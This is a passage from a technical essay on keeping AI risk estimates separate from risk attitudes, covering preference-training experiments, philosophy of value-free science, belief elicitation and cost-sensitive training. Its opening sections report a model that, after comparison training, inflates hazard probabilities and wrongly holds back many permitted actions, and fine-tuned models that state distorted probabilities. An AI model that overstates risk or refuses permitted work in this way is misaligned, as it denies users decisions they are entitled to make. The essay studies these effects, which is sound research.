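After each event in the experiment, the judge picks whichever of two described outcomes is closer to what happened. Even an honest judge can mislead the model this way. Suppose a robot pushes a cube that is equally likely to stop on the left or the right, and never stops in the middle. If the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins when the cube stops on the left, and "middle" wins when it stops on the right, because the middle is closer. Each therefore wins half the time, as do the outcomes in the other two pairs, "middle" against "right" and "left" against "right". The formula can match these results only if all three outcomes have the same probability, so the model learns to give "middle" a probability of one third, even though the cube never stops there.

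Shi and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 read a description of each push and assigned probabilities to 12 outcomes. Nine were hazards, in which the cube fell or the protected object was hit. The researchers ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error to find the true probabilities. After ordinary training on these probabilities, the model's estimates of the total hazard in new layouts were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

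Further training on comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 runs. More comparisons did not help, because even the best solution under the Bradley–Terry penalty would put about 38 points on such outcomes, as the researchers had calculated beforehand. Given the same comparisons, a method that took account of the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on those outcomes.

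The effect on decisions resembled built-in caution. In one example, the true hazard was 20.0% and the model reported 36.7%. The researchers had chosen a threshold of 0.23 for the original model, assuming that a hazard was three times as bad as a successful push was good. With that inherited threshold, the share of pushes that the model wrongly held back rose from 1.7% to about 13%. The average decision was worth 3.2 points less than with the alternative training method, where a successful push is worth 100 points. In layouts outside the training data, it was worth 1.3 to 1.8 points less.

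Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed this loss. But the researchers needed the true hazard rates to find the new threshold, and developers use comparisons precisely when those rates are hard to observe. A new threshold also could not fix every decision. When the model had to choose the best of several pushes in the same layout, or none of them, it chose worse because the extra probability was not spread evenly.

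This model was not tuned for caution, since the judge compared two outcomes only by how close they were to what had happened, not by how harmful they were. The reports became cautious largely because some of the misplaced probability went to physically impossible outcomes that all counted as hazards, such as a cube that fell below the table but came to rest on it. When the researchers removed the impossible outcomes and retrained the model, about 29 points of probability still went to outcomes that never occurred, but the average loss in decisions fell to 0.6 points and might have been zero.

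Even so, the accidental caution suited some users. When a hazard was nine times as bad as a success was good, the distorted model did 5 to 6 points better than the model trained with the alternative method on the same number of comparisons, although both did worse than the original model. The experiment shows that preference training can shift an accurate estimate and leave the model with a level of caution that nobody chose. It involved only one small model and one simulated task, so it cannot show how often this happens in advisory models.

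### Why a cautious choice does not reveal the estimate

Other researchers have found that training language models on harmless, helpful and honest answers makes them more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of such answers. In one test, a model had $10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much, an expected gain of about 15 cents per dollar staked. Mistral-7B staked $5.65 on average before training and $1.05 after. When the researchers told the trained model to love risk, it staked nothing. Across the five models, a 10% increase in scores on ethics questions reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%.

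These results are good evidence of a more cautious risk posture, but they do not show whether the estimates changed. A user acts once the odds reach 1/*r*, so doubling the odds leads to the same action as doubling the cost ratio. Suppose a model used to wait when a patient had a 7% risk and now refers that patient. It may still estimate 7% and have lowered its threshold from 10% to about 5%, or it may have kept the threshold at 10% and raised its estimate to about 13%. If the change is the same for every patient, no number of observed choices can distinguish the two explanations. Similarly, in the earlier investment example, halving the forecast return had the same effect as doubling the investor's risk aversion.

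The bet stated the chances, so a change in preferences is the more natural explanation for Mistral's smaller stakes. But the model may have treated the 33% chance as if it were lower, or learned to avoid gambling. If only the preferences changed, a new user could apply their own threshold to the model's probabilities, but they would have to correct those probabilities first if they had changed.

One solution is to ask the model for its probability separately from its decision. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this before working out which costs would best explain a model's medical decisions. The method assumes that the reported probability is the one behind the decision, which may not be true. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption. If a report includes everything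 the model has inferred about a patient's condition, the model's action should give no further clue to whether the patient is ill. In four medical settings the actions did give further clues, though only small ones for the strongest models. The paper also raises the possibility that fine-tuning leads models to state systematically distorted probabilities.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, also separated the assessment of danger from the response to it. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, assessing emergency patients and investing money. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how to act, and the researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the choices. Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in every task. Grok 4, the sixth, was the boldest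 with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

This is better evidence than choices alone that models respond differently to the same level of perceived danger. But Sun and colleagues did not change the costs or fine-tune the models, and a danger rating, unlike a probability, cannot be checked against outcomes. Cautious ratings could also make a model look bolder than it is. A model that rated a situation at 60 and acted as another model did at a rating of 30 might only have exaggerated the danger.

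A second experiment by Ouyang and colleagues comes closest to testing how cautious training affects estimates. Versions of Mistral-7B read transcripts of large American companies discussing their results with investors, then predicted whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 for a large cut to 1 for a large increase. The average forecast was 0.124 before fine-tuning and 0.001 after training on all three kinds of answer.

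Ouyang and colleagues interpret the lower figure as excessive caution, but they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as 0, so the average would also fall if the model had stopped finding relevant information. Other results make that explanation plausible. The fully trained model's forecasts had no statistically significant relationship with later spending, and its score on a separate test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. Its forecasts were also almost uncorrelated with the original model's. If training had only subtracted a fixed margin, the two sets would have been perfectly correlated, and an investor could have added the margin back.

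Some fine-tuning aims to give a model a chosen attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes training that reliably moved models towards target utility functions, which specify how much an agent values each possible outcome. Prompting alone was ineffective. The tests used questionnaires and choices between lotteries, so they also leave it unclear whether the models' estimates stayed fixed.

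Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a language model to be cautious and then checks its reported probabilities against outcomes, although one would be easy to miss in such a large literature. Researchers could run one by asking a model for probabilities in cases with known outcomes, before and after the fine-tuning, without mentioning the costs of error in the prompt. They would also need to test a copy fine-tuned on similar material without the cautious advice, since any further training might change the reported probabilities. The tests should cover several subjects, because a new user could correct a uniform rise in the log-odds much more easily than one that varied between subjects.

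## Whether an estimate can be free of anyone's costs

The repairs described so far assume that the cautious advice rests on an estimate that someone could report without favouring anyone's costs of error. Some philosophers of science doubt this, arguing that nobody can settle on a probability without judging how bad it would be to get it wrong. Decision theorists have separately objected that a person's choices do not reveal a unique probability, even if the person has one. If either objection were entirely right, designers would have no neutral estimate to separate from the risk posture, or no way to recognise it.

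### Accepting a hypothesis and reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set aside the familiar points that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, because opponents could reply that neither is part of scientific method. Rudner's own argument concerns a step that belongs to the method itself:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
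2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.

Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their work. In Rudner's example, the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Under the threshold formula, if wrongly accepting the drug hypothesis is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist should accept it only if its probability is at least 99.9%. If the ratio for the buckles is 4, 80% is enough.

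Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the rest of the argument to reject its first premise. If the right standard of evidence depends on the cost of a mistake, and that cost differs between users, a scientist cannot accept a hypothesis on behalf of them all. Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician may want the vaccine for a child and a veterinarian for a pet monkey. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 98%, the physician requires 99.9% and the veterinarian requires 90%. The probability is high enough for the veterinarian but not for the physician, so neither accepting nor rejecting the hypothesis is right for both. Adopting the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer for anyone less strict. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of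 them the probability and let each decide, which is the original argument for a separable design.

Jeffrey also criticised a decision rule that in effect makes probabilities depend on costs. Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which minimises the worst expected loss, for problems where nobody knows the starting probabilities. Wald proved that under weak conditions this is the same as minimising the expected loss under the least favourable starting probabilities. In the referral decision, with no evidence about the patient, the least favourable probability is the user's own threshold, because at any other probability either referring or waiting would have a lower expected cost. A user with a cost ratio of 19 would therefore treat the probability of illness as 5%, and a user with a ratio of 1 would treat it as 50%. Jeffrey objected that anyone using such a rule assumes the world is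 sensitive to human likes and dislikes, although he allowed that extreme caution may sometimes be sensible.

### Whether a probability is also something to accept

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that anyone who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. How serious a mistake would be then matters again, this time for the hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that the view looks little like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

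Heather Douglas, who has since become a leading defender of Rudner's side, holds in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values cannot be wholly excluded even from the part of science that weighs evidence. Parker sets out the argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Every estimate of uncertainty is itself somewhat uncertain, and anyone who offers one implies that the remaining doubt is too small to matter. Whether it matters depends partly on what would happen if the estimate were wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) openly states how confident it is in its own estimates of uncertainty. Dethier (2023) gives the example of its high confidence that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

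The rejoinder is right that someone has to decide when an estimate is good enough to publish, but it does not follow that the costs should move the estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks a patient's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The expected cost of waiting is then

$$\tfrac12\times0.05\,c_{FN}+\tfrac12\times0.15\,c_{FN}=0.10\,c_{FN}.$$

This is the same as for a patient whose risk is known to be 10%, whatever value $c_{FN}$ has, so the researcher can report 10% to every user. The costs affect how much more evidence is worth collecting, but they don't justify a higher estimate. A user with a threshold of 8% would refer the patient now but would wait after learning that the risk was 5%, so further research could be useful. A user with a threshold of 50% would wait either way.

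Several recent papers also partly defend Jeffrey's side. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideal reasoner who assigns probabilities perfectly need not make value judgements, although in some cases it should. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that Rudner's argument shows only that science is fallible, and that adding social values to an inference would weaken its justification. That seems right about the content of an estimate, but it is less reassuring about human advisers, who have to put their beliefs into words.

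Gregor Betz, whom Uygun Tunç and Tunç discuss, replies that advisers can avoid the value judgement by qualifying their claims and spelling out the uncertainty. An adviser who is unsure of 10% could say "between 2% and 30%", which is much safer to assert. But a user with a threshold of 10% then also needs a rule for choosing a number within the range. This leaves the value judgement with the user, as Jeffrey wanted, but it gives the user less help.

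Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, argues that advisers can't avoid value judgements in practice, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate. The IPCC's scale, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist whose own probability is hazy and close to 90% must choose a label, and may do so by asking which mistake would be worse. Steele also distinguishes holding a belief privately, which someone can do without deciding to, from publishing it, which is an act with consequences.

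This is a good objection to models that give advice in a few fixed categories, such as a medical model that displays only "low", "medium" or "high" risk. It is much weaker against a model that outputs an unrounded number, because nobody has to decide which side of a boundary each case falls on.

### Values in the construction of a model

An unrounded number could still depend on values that guided the model's construction. Eric Winsberg has argued this about climate models, and Parker reconstructs the argument in four steps. Scientists calculate the probabilities of future changes from the spread of current models' projections. Those projections depend on earlier choices, such as which physical process to add next and how to represent it. The evidence often did not settle these choices, so social values did. Nobody can now correct for those values, because many people made the choices over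 decades and the effects of the choices interact.

If Winsberg is right, the resulting probabilities resemble those of a model with an unrecorded training weight, except that no single number could remove the distortion. Parker accepts that values may have some such influence but thinks Winsberg exaggerates it. Practical reasons can also settle a choice, as when a team adds one process before another because it already has the code or understands that process best. Parker adds that scientists do not know enough to justify precise probabilities for the future climate, and that coarser estimates are less sensitive to modelling choices. A choice that moved a probability from 75% to 80% would leave the IPCC's verdict at "likely", though an equally small change near the edge of a category could alter the verdict.

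Neither Winsberg nor Parker measures how much values have changed any particular probability. Winsberg relies on the general claim that no such choice is free of values, and Parker's alternative explanations are plausible but also untested.

Parker makes a more useful distinction between the evidence scientists choose to collect and what they infer from it. A hospital that cares more about heart attacks than rashes will collect more data on heart attacks. This should make its estimates of heart attack risk more accurate, but there is no reason it should make them higher. A designer who picks one of two equally plausible models because it gives higher risks, however, has put caution into the estimate itself. Jeffrey's position allows the costs of error to influence which evidence scientists collect, but not what they infer from it. Designers can limit the influence on inference by running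 both models and reporting how much the results differ. They will miss some choices, so the separation will be imperfect, but small unnoticed distortions don't justify deliberately adding a large one.

### Why choices do not reveal a unique probability

Even if a neutral estimate exists, an outsider may be unable to infer it from its owner's decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have solved this problem in 1954. He proved that if someone's preferences among uncertain prospects obey certain consistency rules, a single set of probabilities and a utility scale, which measures how much the person values each outcome, together explain them all. His method compares bets that offer the same prize on different events. A person who would rather win €100 if it rains than €100 if it stays dry must think rain is more likely than not.

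That inference assumes that €100 is worth the same to the person in both states of the world. Savage's rules require people to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but a prize could keep its rank and still be worth more in one state than in another. The probability is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state, and the person's choices can't confirm this assumption.

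Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between a ticket that pays €100 if her house floods next year and one that pays €50 if it does not. If money is worth the same to her whether or not it floods, her probability of a flood, *p*, satisfies 100*p* = 50(1 − *p*), so *p* is one third. But she may need money more after a flood. If each euro would then be worth twice as much to her, the equation becomes 200*p* = 50(1 − *p*), and *p* is one fifth.

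| Pays if flooded | Pays if dry | Expected utility if *p* = 1/3 and money is worth the same | Expected utility if *p* = 1/5 and money is worth double after a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | €0 | 33.3 | 40 |
| €0 | €50 | 33.3 | 40 |
| €60 | €30 | 40 | 48 |
| €30 | €60 | 50 | 60 |

The last column is always 1.2 times the one before it, so all possible tickets rank in the same order under both explanations. In general, multiplying the utility of every outcome in one state by *k* and dividing the odds of that state by *k* changes no choice. Offering the homeowner more bets would therefore not show which explanation is correct. Similarly, observing more of a language model's choices could not show whether cautious training had changed its estimates or its threshold.

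### Asking someone who has a stake

Asking the homeowner for her probability and paying her for a good answer does not necessarily solve the problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988) analyses three ways to pay an expert for a probability. In the lottery method, the expert compares two tickets for the same prize. One pays if the event happens, and the other pays with a known probability, which an interviewer adjusts until the expert is indifferent between them. In the second method, the expert sets a price for a promissory note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens, and that price reveals the expert's probability. The third method uses a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

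| The expert | Lottery | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|
| Values every extra euro equally | Gives the true belief | Gives the true belief |
| Does not, but has no other stake in the event | Gives the true belief | Gives the true belief only as the payments approach zero |
| Does not, and has a stake in the event | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

The lottery shows where the error comes from. Let π be the expert's true probability, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the utility of the prize if the event happens and if it does not. The ticket on the event is worth $\pi g_1$. A ticket that wins with an independent probability *q* is worth $q\,(\pi g_1+(1-\pi)g_0)$. Setting these equal and rearranging gives

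$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{g_1}{g_0}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This is the formula for a training weight, with $g_1/g_0$ in place of *w*. If the homeowner believes the risk of a flood is 20% and a prize would be worth twice as much to her after a flood, she will report 33%. Her report is too high for the same mathematical reason as the estimate of a model trained with a weight of 2, although she is only trying to choose the better ticket.

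Smaller prizes would not correct her report. Bruno de Finetti had suggested that an interviewer could ignore the curvature of an expert's utility if the payments were small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, found that the expert's fortune must also be independent of the event. Suppose the flood would halve the homeowner's wealth and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra euro is then worth about twice as much to her after a flood, however small the payment.

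Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested how having a stake in an event affects the probability people report for it. Participants reported the probabilities of various results from rolling two ten-sided dice, and a quadratic scoring rule determined their pay. Some also received a bonus if the event happened. Unlike the homeowner, they gained if it happened, so a risk-averse participant should value extra money less in that case and report a lower probability. Participants with a bonus did report significantly lower probabilities. Larger scoring payments increased the bias, and removing them reduced it but made the answers noisier. When participants could also bet on the event, those who bet more tended to give more biased reports.

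Unlike these participants, a model in ordinary training corresponds to an expert who values every euro equally, because the training minimises an average penalty. A fixed bonus whenever a patient recovers would not change the model's best report, since the report has no effect on the bonus, but multiplying the penalty for missed illness would. Designers therefore have to watch for outcomes that change the size of the penalty for a bad report, rather than for every reward that depends on the outcome.

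### What outcomes can settle

Armantier and Treich could detect the bias because they knew the dice's true probabilities. Outside the laboratory, outcome data allow a similar check. The homeowner's choices are consistent with a flood probability of either one fifth or one third. But if about 200 of 1,000 comparable houses flood each year, only one fifth matches the data, and that rate doesn't depend on how much she would need money after a flood.

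The outcomes do not show whether the forecaster believed one third and was mistaken, or believed one fifth and reported a higher figure because of her stake. The difference matters to someone studying her psychology, but much less to someone who wants to reuse her forecasts, because recalibration works whatever she believed. For reuse, checking her reports against outcomes resolves the identification problem.

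The check depends on someone's choice of what to count. The prostate model described earlier counts only high-grade cancer, which reflects a judgement that finding low-grade cancer does little good. A user who disagrees can't fix this by changing the threshold and needs a model that predicts a different outcome. Being calibrated also doesn't make an estimate the only correct one, since two quite different models were both calibrated in the earlier example of 300 patients.

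A previous user's costs can also affect the outcomes in the training data. Suppose a cautious hospital treats everyone whose risk of dying is at least 5%, and treatment halves the risk. Patients who would have had a 10% risk without treatment die 5% of the time, so a model trained on the hospital's records may estimate their risk at 5%. That estimate is calibrated in the hospital but too low for a new user who treats only patients with a risk of at least 8%. The new user would leave these patients untreated, and 10% of them would die. To correct the estimates, the user needs to know who received treatment and how well it worked, or to have outcomes from similar patients who did not receive it.

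Outcomes help least with events that do not repeat, such as the amount of warming by 2100. Parker notes that climate researchers sometimes publish precise probabilities that they would agree do not accurately summarize what they know, partly because the methods for producing them are readily available. Nobody can recalibrate a forecast of a one-time event before acting on it, so users have to judge it by how the forecasters made it, including which choices the evidence left open and how much different choices would change the answer.

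## Whether separation loses accuracy

A risk estimate that isn't skewed toward any user's costs of error may still not lead to the best decisions, because no model learns everything its data contain. Doctors who act when the risk reaches 5% mainly need a model that can distinguish a 3% risk from an 8% one, but a model trained without their threshold might be better at distinguishing 40% from 70%. If so, separation would make the model reusable by others but worse for its first user.

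*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) describes a long-standing debate over whether to train each model on the costs of the decision at hand, or to train it on a general-purpose loss and apply the costs afterwards. The two methods lead to the same decisions when data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern, so the dispute is about models with limited data or flexibility.

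### Learning and choosing

In *Misaligned by Design*, the economist David Autor joined Caplin, Martin and Marx, who had trained the X-ray networks described earlier, to test whether a training weight helps even the user it is meant for. They argue that training determines both what a network looks for in an image and what it reports given what it finds. A weight has the right effect on the reports, because it shifts each one to suit the user's cost ratio, but it also affects what the network learns to look for. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters in small steps that reduce the training penalty, so a pattern that barely reduces the penalty has little influence on the network.

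Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, and a network has identified a group whose risk is 50%. A further pattern in the images would split this group into halves with risks of 20% and 80%. Without a weight, the network does best to report the actual risks, and finding the pattern lowers the group's average logarithmic penalty from 0.693 to 0.500. With a weight of 99, the best report is 99% before the split and 96% or 99.7% after it, so finding the pattern hardly changes the reports.

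The next table compares the savings per patient. It scales the weighted penalty as Autor and colleagues did in their experiments, so that reporting the base rate of 1% for every patient has the same penalty in both columns.

| What the network could learn | Saving without a weight | Saving with a weight of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| To split a 50% risk into 20% and 80% | 0.193 | 0.005 |
| To split a 1% risk into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0025 |

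The bottom row complicates the argument. A user with a cost ratio of 99 refers patients once their risk reaches 1%, so this user needs to tell 0.2% from 1.8%, but not 20% from 80%. The weight cuts the reward for the first distinction by only about a third, and the reward for the second by 97%. A weight therefore shifts learning towards the user's threshold, as supporters of weighted training hope. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are very easy. Their theory explains how a weight could do harm, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

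### Weighted training against later adjustment

The main experiment used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. Autor and colleagues trained deep networks to tell the diseases apart, and emphasised four of them, one at a time. Weighted training gave the chosen disease 99 times the weight of any other class. The alternative was to train without weights, multiply the reported probability of that disease by 99 and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, emphasising the hardest class in each.

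The table compares both methods on two scores, each averaged over five runs. Weighted loss is the penalty that weighted training is designed to minimise, and it is calculated from the reported probabilities. Classification utility depends only on the final label, and correctly labelling the emphasised class counts 99 times as much.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
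|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

*Lower is better for weighted loss, and higher is better for utility.*

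Later adjustment gave a lower weighted loss in every case, even though weighted training is designed to minimize that loss. For pneumonia, the worst adjusted run had a lower loss than the best weighted run. The decisions improved much less. Utility rose by 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, and did not change for the other two diseases. On the photographs, the loss fell by 27% and 15%, but utility rose by less than 1% because nearly all the labels were already right.

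A hospital that predicts one disease should expect even smaller differences. Autor and colleagues note a statistically significant but economically small effect in an earlier experiment that only separated pneumonia from everything else. This fits Elkan's 2001 conjecture that putting costs into training might make little difference. It also fits a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded that including the costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are included.

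The weight may also have done harm in a simpler way, by letting chance features of a few images distort the network. Only about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 190, showed pneumonia, and the weight gave them nearly a quarter of the total influence. Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, based on a classic result that unweighted regressions are more precise when all cases are equally noisy. They reject it because weighted training beat unweighted training when the unweighted reports were left unadjusted. But unadjusted reports score worse under the weighted loss because they estimate the actual probability of pneumonia, so that comparison is weak evidence about noise. The experiment is good evidence that a large weight can damage a flexible network, but the reason is less certain.

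### A boundary with the wrong slope

Finocchiaro and colleagues show that separation can fail when the model is too simple. Their example has two inputs, which we can think of as the results of a blood test. The reading, $x_1$, tends to be positive in ill patients and negative in healthy ones. The spread, $x_2$, is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from patient to patient. Half of the patients are ill. Readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $x_2$, centred on $x_2$ for ill patients and on $-x_2$ for healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of illness are

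$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{2x_2^2}=\frac{2x_1}{x_2}.$$

A user with a cost ratio of *r* acts when the odds reach 1/*r*, which means when

$$x_1\ge-\tfrac12\,x_2\ln r.$$

This boundary is a straight line through the origin, and its slope depends on the cost ratio. For a ratio of 5, the user should refer patients whose reading is at least −0.80 times their spread.

Suppose the designer fits a linear model, whose log-odds are $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, by minimising cross-entropy (the average logarithmic penalty). The data look the same if we reverse the sign of every reading and swap the ill patients with the healthy ones. Because of this symmetry, the best fit sets $w_2$ to zero and ignores the spread. Every cut-off on the report is then a cut-off on the reading alone, so changing it moves the boundary sideways without tilting it.

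| Patient | Reading | Spread | True risk | Right action at a threshold of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 0.4 | 12% | Wait |
| B | −0.4 | 0.8 | 27% | Refer |

The linear model gives both patients the same report, so no threshold or recalibration can separate them, but a rule trained on the user's costs could. If that rule refers patients when $x_1+0.80x_2$ is at least zero, A scores −0.08 and waits, while B scores 0.24 and sees a specialist.

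However, the cost-trained rule fails when the costs change. A user who considers both errors equally bad should refer a patient with a reading of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2, whose risk is 73%, but not one with a reading of −0.1 and a spread of 0.9, whose risk is 44%. The rule gives the safer patient the higher score, 0.62 against 0.26, so no cut-off gives this user both correct decisions. The designer can fix both designs by adding the ratio $x_1/x_2$ as an input. The model trained without costs can then report every risk exactly, and each user can apply their own threshold.

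Training with a weight is not guaranteed to produce the right slope either. Finocchiaro and colleagues construct a case with a threshold of 30% and four kinds of patient, whose risks are 12%, 42%, 58% and 88%. One linear rule gives the correct decision for all four. But the patients at 42% make up only 5% of the total, and weighted cross-entropy fits the more common kinds so closely that it wrongly leaves the patients at 42% waiting.

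A type of loss that Finocchiaro and colleagues call an embedding does work if the class of models contains a rule that makes the best decisions. They prove that, under a further technical condition, a model that comes close to minimising such a loss also comes close to the best decisions. One example is the weighted hinge loss, which penalises scores in proportion to how far they fall short of the correct side. However, the ideal output of a model trained with an embedding is only the decision, so a later user cannot recover a probability from it.

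### Results on small datasets

Finocchiaro and colleagues also compared the methods on data from this example and on three public datasets. They first used linear models and 500 samples, averaging the results over 100 random repetitions, then tried larger samples and a four-layer network. One public dataset, German Credit, classifies borrowers as good or bad risks, and one type of error costs five times as much as the other. The table gives a normalised cost of the errors, so lower is better.

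| Data | Model | Samples | Cross-entropy, then a cut-off search | Embedding | Weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Linear | 500 | 0.395 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| Example | Linear | 10,000 | 0.391 | 0.304 | 0.313 |
| Example | Network | 10,000 | 0.331 | 0.303 | 0.317 |
| German Credit | Linear | 500 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| German Credit | Linear | 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.573 |
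| German Credit | Network | 1,000 | 0.614 | 0.608 | 0.602 |

With linear models, training on the costs was clearly better. On the other two datasets, where the task is to sort students or people at risk of diabetes into three classes, the methods nearly tied at 500 samples. On the diabetes dataset, all the methods scored between 0.716 and 0.746, with standard errors above 0.03.

### Why the two studies disagree

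The results disagree mostly because the models differ in flexibility. Autor and colleagues used a 121-layer network for the X-rays and a model with 86 million parameters for the photographs, whereas a linear model has one parameter per input. In the blood-test example, twenty times as much data barely helped the separated linear model, because more data cannot correct a slope that the model cannot represent. Replacing it with a network closed about two thirds of the gap. On German Credit, the methods performed nearly equally with the network.

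The amount of data can also affect how well the cut-off is chosen. Finocchiaro and colleagues tried random cut-offs and kept the one that did best on a validation set, rather than calculating it from the costs. Such a search is unstable with so few cases. On the student data, it raised the cost from 0.785 without any adjustment to 0.841. Some of the apparent loss from separation at 500 samples may therefore come from the search. Autor and colleagues used the formula, which needs no search.

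The studies also used different measures. The largest gains for separation in *Misaligned by Design* are in weighted loss, which falls as the probabilities improve, even if no decision changes. Finocchiaro and colleagues counted only the cost of decisions. By that measure, the X-ray results range from a tie to a modest advantage for separation, which is much easier to reconcile with the near-tie between networks on German Credit.

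Some of the network results even support Autor and colleagues. On the full student data, weighted cross-entropy had a cost of 0.677, against 0.589 for cross-entropy with a searched cut-off and 0.574 for the embedding. Separation did worse on the diabetes data, with a cost of 0.754 against about 0.65 for both cost-trained methods. But the network trained on plain cross-entropy did worse there than the linear model even on its own training data, and searching for a cut-off didn't help it at all, so the higher cost looks more like a failure of training than an effect of separation.

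A designer with a flexible model and thousands of cases can therefore probably leave the costs of error out of training and lose little or no accuracy. The risk is greater for a designer who needs a simple formula with a few inputs, such as a score that nurses add up by hand. Comparing models trained with and without the costs on held-out cases would show whether accuracy is lost. If it is, a more flexible model or better-chosen inputs may recover it.

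Decision-focused learning goes furthest in using costs during training. It trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions, often in problems with many predictions and one joint decision. Suppose a delivery firm predicts travel times and then picks the fastest route. Overestimating every route by ten minutes doesn't change the choice, but a one-minute error between two close routes can. A standard loss would penalise the harmless error far more. Finocchiaro and colleagues credit Elmachtoub and Grigas, and Wilder and colleagues, with real improvements from such methods. They suspect that their own theory is relevant but have not extended it to these harder problems. For a model that will change hands, the drawback is the same as for the tilted boundary. The firm's predictor may suit only the firm's decision, so a user with a different decision may have to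 train again.

### One predictor for every cost ratio

Both camps assume that a model learns either from one user's costs or from none. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proposes a third option, training one predictor to serve a whole family of losses. The paper gives the example of someone who may have an infectious disease. Letting that person go for a walk and letting them work in a nursing home carry very different risks, but both decisions depend on the same probability that the person is infected.

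The guarantee compares the predictor with a chosen class *H* of simpler rules, such as all linear ones. A predictor *p* is an omnipredictor for *H* and a family of losses if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\le\min_{h\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon.$$

Here *y* is the outcome, and $k_\ell$ converts a probability into the best action for that loss as if the probability were exactly right. For a referral decision, $k_\ell$ is a threshold on the probability. The left side is what a user loses by applying their own threshold to the shared predictor. The right side is what they would lose with the best rule in the class for their loss function, plus a small allowance ε. The best rule can differ between users, so the shared predictor has to match each user's best rule to within ε.

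This answers the objection from the blood-test example, but it requires a nonlinear model. Gopalan and colleagues give a similar example in which the risk is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. A user with a threshold of 20% needs the boundary $x_2=4x_1$, and one with a threshold of 50% needs $x_2=x_1$. No single linear score can produce both lines, even after recalibration. An omnipredictor for linear rules must therefore be more complicated than the rules it competes with. Finocchiaro and colleagues accept that omnipredictors are valuable when costs vary or are unknown, but object that such results often assume very rich models. These may be impractical on small devices or in advertising auctions, which need answers almost instantly.

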